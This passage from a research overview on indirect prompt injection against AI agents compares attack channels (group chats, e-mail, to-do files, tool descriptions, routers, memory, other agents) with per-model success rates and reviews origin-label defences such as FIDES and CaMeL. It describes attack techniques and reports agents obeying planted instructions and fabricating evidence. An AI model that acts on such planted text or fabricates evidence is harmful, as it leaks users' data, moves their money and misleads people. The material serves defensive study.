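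The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that outsiders can't reach. Google's tool for connecting agents to databases followed redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted input could send it to an internal address. The flaw in Google's tool was rated 8 out of 10 for severity, and the one in Rapid7's software was rated 2.7. Google's fix confirms that its tool could reach addresses it shouldn't, but not that an instruction travelled between agents inside Google. A single agent would have been enough to exploit the flaw.

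According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec argues that protocol pivoting is just a form of prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) likewise describes attacks between agents more generally as a variant of prompt injection. Both seem right about the cause, since every version starts with a model that treats untrusted text as an instruction. But forwarding changes what the attacker can achieve, because the second agent may have tools that the first lacks, and may accept instructions from another agent that it would refuse from an untrusted source.

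Forwarding also lets an instruction spread. Microsoft Research attacked a live internal platform on which more than 100 agents acted for different people. Planted instructions passed from agent to agent over several steps and collected private data. When the researchers introduced a false claim through an agent with a good reputation, other agents joined in and invented convincing evidence for it. In August 2026 Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL reported that instructions can also copy themselves through the files that agents use as memory, according to *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*.

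If Vervier is right, most of the remedies are old. Syed recommends that servers treat everything an agent sends them as untrusted, check the real network address at the moment of connection and not follow redirects by default. These checks would have stopped the attack on Google's tool however many agents the instruction had passed through. They work less well when the second agent is allowed to do the forwarded job, such as e-mailing a customer list. The server receives a valid request from a trusted agent, and only a rule requiring a person's approval before the list leaves the company would stop it.

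## Comparing the channels and labelling results by origin

Researchers usually test one channel at a time, using different agents, tasks and attack texts, so success rates are hard to compare across studies. Two experiments in 2026 tested the same agents on many channels.

### LivePI: one assistant, seven ways in

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose skills marketplace attackers had already targeted. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files, browse the web and use its owner's chat and e-mail accounts. The researchers installed it on a rented server with test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, a folder of invented personal files, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small amount of real money. A successful attack therefore sent a real e-mail or moved real money, but the researchers controlled the accounts.

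The attacks had five goals: e-mail wallet files to an outsider, switch off the server's firewall and updates, download and run a script, send out a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers combined these with 12 techniques, such as hiding the request at the end of a checklist or inventing a record of earlier approvals. This gave 169 workable cases, which they ran on each of five models. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text affected the agent and the attack achieved its goal. A GPT-5.3 model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers also checked sent mail, settings and transactions.

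| Where the attack text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| E-mail | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local to-do file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
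| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chat | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

The last row is calculated from the others. It matters because the group-chat result comes more from OpenClaw's software than from the models. OpenClaw's default setting let anyone in a group address the assistant, and the software passed their messages to the model in the same role as the owner's. Tool results had a separate role, so strictly speaking the group messages were not poisoned tool results. The software presented a stranger as the user. Changing the role might not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that how text sounds affects models more than its role does.

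In the repository attacks, the malicious code ran when the agent imported the package, so the model never had to follow a planted instruction.

Zhao and colleagues found that the agent repeatedly trusted instructions from unverified people in group chats and followed planted steps mixed into a legitimate task. In the to-do file test, the user asked the agent to complete the items in order, which made a planted item look like part of the job. In the e-mail test, the user only asked it to check five messages and reply, so some of the difference between the two channels may come from the user's request.

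The researchers also built a two-layer defence. A filter checks text for suspicious phrases before the model reads it, and a set of fixed rules then allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. They tested the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex, and no attack reached its goal. On ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. But they wrote seven of the rules for the kinds of resources under attack, such as the wallet, and many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules. They don't claim that the defence protects agents in general.

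### The same text in 36 places

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the attack text the same and changed only its location. They tested 36 locations across coding, office and general tool-use tasks, and counted an attack only if the agent had read the text. GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. For example, it followed an instruction to write a database query with a security hole 79% of the time when the instruction was in the README and 28% when it was in data files.

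Instructions in a tool's description were even more effective. GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction to copy the system's account file every time it was in a tool description, but only 17% of the time in the README and 5% in data files. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across existing tests. Undefended models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks through web pages and local files, but only 57% on average through skill files, and 62% and 76% in two tests that included poisoned tool descriptions. Those tests used different attack texts, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

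The model mattered even more than the location. In coding tasks, the average attack success rate was 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for GPT-5.4, 0.6% for GPT-5.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 5. But a low rate against one fixed text can be misleading. Guo and colleagues trained a program to write attacks against the older GPT-4o, then tried those attacks on GPT-5.4. They succeeded in 33.3% of 30 cases, while three standard attacks failed every time. The successful text was written to look like a new message from the user and repeated the user's real task.

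### The channels side by side

In the table below, "real" means that someone used the channel outside research, "demonstrated" means that researchers made it work on a real product or live system, and "simulated" means that it has worked only in a laboratory.

| Channel | What the attacker must hold | How much of the result they control | Who is reached | How long it lasts | Who might notice | Evidence |
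|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page found by search | A site that ranks for the right queries | One or more entries in a list | Anyone whose agent searches the topic | Until the search engine drops it | Search company, security firms | Real campaigns, no confirmed agent victim |
| Comment on a public page | Usually a free account | A sentence or two | Anyone whose agent retrieves the page | Until someone deletes it | Moderators, readers | Real planting by sellers; effect simulated |
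| Hidden or cloaked page | The site or its lapsed domain | The whole page | Agents that visit | As long as the attacker keeps the site | Scanners, for hidden text; few people, for cloaking | Hidden text real; cloaking demonstrated |
| Document sent or shared | A way to send or share a file | The whole file | One person or team | Until someone deletes it | The recipient, if the text is visible | Demonstrated |
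| Code project or instruction file | A published project, or a page that starts a download | The whole file | Everyone who copies or downloads it | Until someone removes it | Maintainers, reviewers | Real |
| E-mail, ticket or error report | An address, a public form or a copied key | A few fields | Usually one organisation per message | While the agent can still look it up | Staff who handle it | Error reports and code issues real; e-mail demonstrated |
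| Company behind an API | The service itself | Every field | All its customers | As long as they use it | Customers who compare providers | Simulated, for one seller's listing |
| Installed or remote tool | A package, a stolen account or a server | Every field, for each user separately | Everyone who connects or updates | Until users remove it | Code scanners; few people, for remote servers | Theft and poisoned descriptions real; false results simulated |
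| Router | The router | Every result, and the model's replies | All its customers | Until they switch | Few people, since the user's log shows the original result | Altered replies real; altered results simulated |
| Agent's memory | Text that the agent saves | The saved entry | One user, or all who share the memory | Weeks or longer | A user who checks the memory | Demonstrated |
| Another agent | Text that a connected agent reads | The request it passes on | Users of the connected agents | One task, or longer if saved | Few people, since each step looks permitted | Demonstrated |

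Attackers who control more of the result usually need to own more infrastructure, and fewer people can catch them. A moderator can delete a planted comment without knowing it was aimed at an agent, but a user would have to compare the text sent with the text received to discover that a router had changed it.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences for the Model Context Protocol belong, assigns each attack to the party that can stop it earliest. It finds that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the marketplaces where people find servers.

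### How an origin label works

An origin label, stored next to a piece of text, records who could have written it. Ordinary software can use the label to limit what the agent does after reading the text. Because that software enforces the limit, a persuasive passage can't override it the way one can override the role labels that Ye and colleagues tested.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that works in three steps:

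1. When a tool returns data, the software marks it as trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$).
2. Anything the agent makes from that data inherits the label, and one untrusted ingredient makes the whole untrusted.
3. Before a tool call that could do harm, such as a payment, the software checks the labels and stops the call if the decision to make it depended on untrusted data.

In symbols, data $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has the label

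$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

A separate label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read a file, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read an e-mail, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cleo. This limits data theft even when the model follows a planted instruction.

Step 2 is difficult because nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context led to a decision, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, everything an agent decides after reading even one e-mail from a stranger is untrusted.

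CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this with a split agent like the one Zychlinski proposed for web pages. The planning model writes a program of tool calls from the user's request alone, and an isolated model reads the untrusted data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL also tracks which values depend on which data and checks each tool call against its rules.

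FIDES also shows its main model placeholders instead of untrusted values, but the model can read a value if necessary. After doing so, it can no longer make calls that require trust. If it needs only a yes-or-no answer, the isolated model can read the value and supply the answer instead, and the rules can permit the next step because one word can hardly contain an instruction.

### One reply with two labels

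AgentDojo, a widely used test of planted instructions, simulates a bank, an office, a travel service and a Slack workspace. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change the account password if there is a suspicious transaction. Suppose the bank's tool returns this invented record:

| Field | Value | Who wrote it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €4,900 | The bank's system | Trusted |
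| Date | 2 November 2026 | The bank's system | Trusted |
| Subject | Free text of any length | The person who sent the payment | Untrusted |

If the software puts a single label on the whole reply, the subject line makes all of it untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

The agent can then read the amount, but the software blocks the password change, even if the subject is just "rent". If each field has its own label, the agent sees the amount, the date and a placeholder for the subject. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed the task this way. Its model flagged a large payment as suspicious without reading the subject, and changed the password.

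That success has a weakness because the sender chooses the amount, even though the bank records it. A stranger could trigger a password change by making a large payment. The agent would also miss a small payment with a suspicious subject line.

The researchers measured what a single label costs across AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model and no attacks taking place:

| Share of tasks completed | No checks | Checks, and the model reads everything | FIDES with checks |
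|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the untrusted fields recovered much of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the rules already allowed most of the tools and the placeholders only confused the model. With the checks on, the researchers counted no real successful injections. But they had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. Before seeing any attacks, a real developer has to work out which fields strangers can write to.

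### What the newer systems cost

With CaMeL, the share of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on the model. *LACUNA* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published AgentDojo results, in which o4-mini completed 62.5–81.4% of tasks, depending on the domain, and one attack in 949 succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half the tasks in three domains and 1.4% in travel, with no successful attacks.

Small models do worse. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared five defences on 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In four of the defences, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that the software enforces. In the fifth, their own CapLite, the model proposes actions and fixed rules determine whether they run.

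| Defence | What the model writes | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of linked tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist of arguments | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
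| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules check | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Attacks got through when a small model wrote faulty permissions, but when it wrote a faulty program for CaMeL, the program didn't run and the user's task failed, which is safer but less useful. CapLite commits to its list of changes, such as payments or messages, before it reads any tool result, and it allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other deciding value. If the user asks to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, which counted as a failure in the test.

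Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think such comparisons are unfair to labels. Many real agents ask the user to approve every consequential step, so an undefended agent that scores 75% does so with unlimited human help. They built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and told its model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. With o3-mini and no human approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential step.

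PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, the user approves the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but an eleventh task that the user overlooks becomes trusted too. The to-do file in LivePI had a planted item of this kind.

Labels on parts of a page can work well when the agent doesn't need to read the untrusted part. In a test on copies of Reddit and GitLab, PRUDENTIA marked users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. When asked to upvote or comment on a post, it resisted every attack and never needed approval. An agent that used one label for its whole context needed approval for every consequential step, because the posts made the whole context untrusted.

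*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest drop in task completion, at most three percentage points below an undefended agent across eight tests. Its system keeps a separate origin for each argument, memory record and output field, and checks what a call would do against what the user's request authorises. Most of the security gain came from checking the effects of calls, so the result is only partly evidence for origin labels. The tested version can also restore calls that its origin check would block, and the paper's formal guarantee doesn't cover that version.

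Text loses its label when it passes through a program that wasn't built to carry labels. So PACE searches the program's output for protected values and common encodings of them, but it can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

### Passing on only the fields the agent needs

Another approach, as with the support ticket, is to remove the untrusted text instead of labelling it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. If an agent needs only an e-mail address from a contact lookup, the system drops any phone number, description or comments returned with it.

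Before each tool call, their system prompts the model to specify the expected data, its format and its limits. An age, for example, must be a number between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a separate model request extracts only the data that fits. Developers don't have to adapt each tool by removing fields in advance, but the model doing the extraction still reads the attacker's text.

Some tasks need a long passage, such as an e-mail that the user wants summarised. For these, the system gives the model the passage and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the part that triggered the call. With both steps, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was below 1% for three open models. The tests used three standard attacks, none written to get around this defence.

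An attacker's e-mail address still passes the format check, and a false claim in a long passage triggers no tool call.

### What a label can't show

An origin label doesn't show whether a result is true. A false temperature from a trusted weather service would still be labelled trusted, as would text from an approved website that someone had broken into.

Labels also offer little protection to an agent that only searches and answers. Its web pages may all be untrusted, but it makes no payments and sends no messages, so the rules have nothing to block. The fake recommendations in SearchGEO and WARP would still reach the answer. Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only change text as successful injections, though they acknowledge that a malicious e-mail could make the isolated model produce an empty summary. Xu and colleagues likewise leave the wording of messages and final answers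 unprotected. A stricter rule could block untrusted text from messages, but then the agent couldn't forward a summary of the user's e-mail.

A careless rule can also make untrusted data look trusted. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines a monitor that accepted any payee or contact who had already appeared as a sender or recipient. An outsider could meet that condition with a forged message. The fix was to accept names only from the results of the agent's own lookups.

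That fix fails if the tool answering the lookup is malicious. FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA all assume honest tools, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly leave poisoned tools out of scope. FIDES stores labels in a metadata field beside the data. If the tool's publisher fills in that field, a compromised tool can mark its own false results as trusted, and later checks will accept them. Costa and colleagues avoided this in their tests by adding the labels in their own code around each tool.

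A host application could do the same and treat everything from a third-party server as untrusted, whatever the server claims. This would stop a bad tool from triggering a payment, but the agent still couldn't tell that the tool's answer was false. It also wouldn't stop a router from changing the text after the host has labelled it.
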